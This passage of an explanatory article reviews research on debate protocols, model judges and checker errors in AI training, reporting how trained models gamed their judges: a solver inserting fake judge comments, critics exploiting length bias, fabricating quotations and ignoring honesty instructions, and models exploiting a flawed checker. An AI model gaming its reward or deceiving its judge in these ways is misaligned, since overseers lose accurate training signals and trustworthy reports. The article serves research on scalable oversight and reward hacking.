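The first three pairings were the only ones in which the critic classified answers better than a judge that read only the answer. All five models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis. In each of the last two pairings, both of the audit's conditions failed, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

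A reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often, even when they guess. The researchers replied that, for the first pairing, guessing at the same acceptance rates would produce a gap of about 1 point rather than the observed 14. Debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives reasons to doubt that the judges verify as well as the table suggests. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard questions, but the researchers suspect that judges often just approve the critic's opinion. The verification rates come only from correct verdicts, so they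 can't show what happens when a judge accepts a critic's mistake. An audit should also test the judge with critics that are confidently wrong.

The update also added mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One was gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate scored 74.6% and consultancy 68.2%. But the same judge scored 75.0% when it read the proposed solution without further argument. Debate's advantage here seems to come only from the consultant's arguments making the judge less accurate, which a comparison with consultancy alone would not reveal.

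The judge's instructions can also cause errors. The original prompt for the first pairing told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and work through an example. Some judges then invented counterexamples, made arithmetic mistakes in them, and rejected solutions that both the solver and the critic had correctly endorsed. Running the program on each supposed counterexample would have exposed these mistakes.

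### Training against a frozen judge

All these tests measure a protocol before the model adapts to it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports what happened during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge's verdicts provide the reward.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained criticised each solution before the judge saw it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six were to accept, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

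Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less accurate. The solver learned to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

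With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on known answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small and based on three runs without a critic and four with one. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Debate also had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for solving, so slower learning may explain some of the delay before the judge became less reliable.

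The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge was biased towards long text. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The penalty stabilised training, but it also stops a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

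Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic also routinely invented quotations from the solution. A string match against the solution would have caught these with almost no computation. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

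In a separate test, the researchers trained a critic with the right answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to help the judge, which fits the second condition in Elasky's audit.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The DeepMind team points out that the model Wells and colleagues used had almost mastered the problems before training, so they had to weaken it by limiting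 its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Both experiments rewarded the critic for every rejection, including mistaken ones. Their different outcomes suggest that success depends on details such as how long the critiques are, who speaks last and how hard the problems are. The outcomes also show why a developer should measure the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse.

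### How errors in automatic checks affect training

Some training uses a program in place of a model judge, such as one that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs a test suite. Gupta and Joshi reviewed how errors in both kinds of checker affect training. If a checker gives 1 point for an accepted answer and makes its mistakes at random, then on average:

reward for a right answer = 1 − false rejection rate

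reward for a wrong answer = false acceptance rate

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, and the model learns from this difference. With a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so training should be slower but still favour correct answers. If J is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

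Models can learn surprisingly well from random errors, but not from errors they can trigger deliberately. The four examples in the table come from different models and tasks:

| Kind of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in both directions | The reward is reversed for 40% of questions | Accuracy reaches 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| False rejections | An answer checker rejects correct answers written in unexpected ways | Accuracy reaches 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after repairs |
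| False acceptances that the model doesn't learn to exploit | Weak tests accept some wrong programs | The reward rises by 8 points, but accuracy on new problems doesn't change |
| False acceptances that the model can trigger | A checker accepts wrong answers containing the word "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw |

False rejections matter most when right answers are rare or the checker always rejects the same kind of answer. On hard problems, rejecting the only correct attempt removes the one useful example. If a checker always rejects a certain format, the model may learn to avoid it. In one study, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. At the same J, false acceptances do somewhat more damage than false rejections, even when both are random.

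False acceptances become dangerous when the model can reproduce what caused them, as with the cheating on coding tests described earlier. Even a very low initial error rate can grow during training, because each success makes the model more likely to use the trick again. But a flaw that the model never finds does little harm, and an exploit that works only half the time may yield too little reward for training to reinforce it.

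Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model judges that write out their verdicts mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A strict rule is therefore usually the safer source of reward for questions with a definite answer. Test suites are an exception, because they often accept wrong programs.

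The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. A Llama model collapsed when the reward was wrong for 30% of questions, although the reward's J of 0.4 predicted only slower learning.

### Repeating the tests as models improve

A judge's error rates can change even if the judge stays the same. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. They recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and at the end of training.

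A better judge can also shrink the benefit of debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in their first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scored about the same as before, but consultancy scored higher with the new judge. A developer who upgrades the judge may find that the critic is no longer worth using.

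Testing the trained model with a stronger judge isn't enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write deceptive outputs while training with one judge, and these outputs also scored well on a public benchmark that uses a different model as its judge. Watching the reward on new questions isn't enough either. In the DeepMind experiment, tricks that fooled the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, so the reward on those problems rose too.

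The developer therefore needs questions with trusted answers that the model never trains on. If the judge's false acceptance rate on these questions starts to rise, the developer can stop training or repair the check. Adding trusted answers to training helps only if they are frequent. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model had learned to exploit a flawed checker. Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step meant that learning was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the pattern that the flawed checker wrongly accepted.
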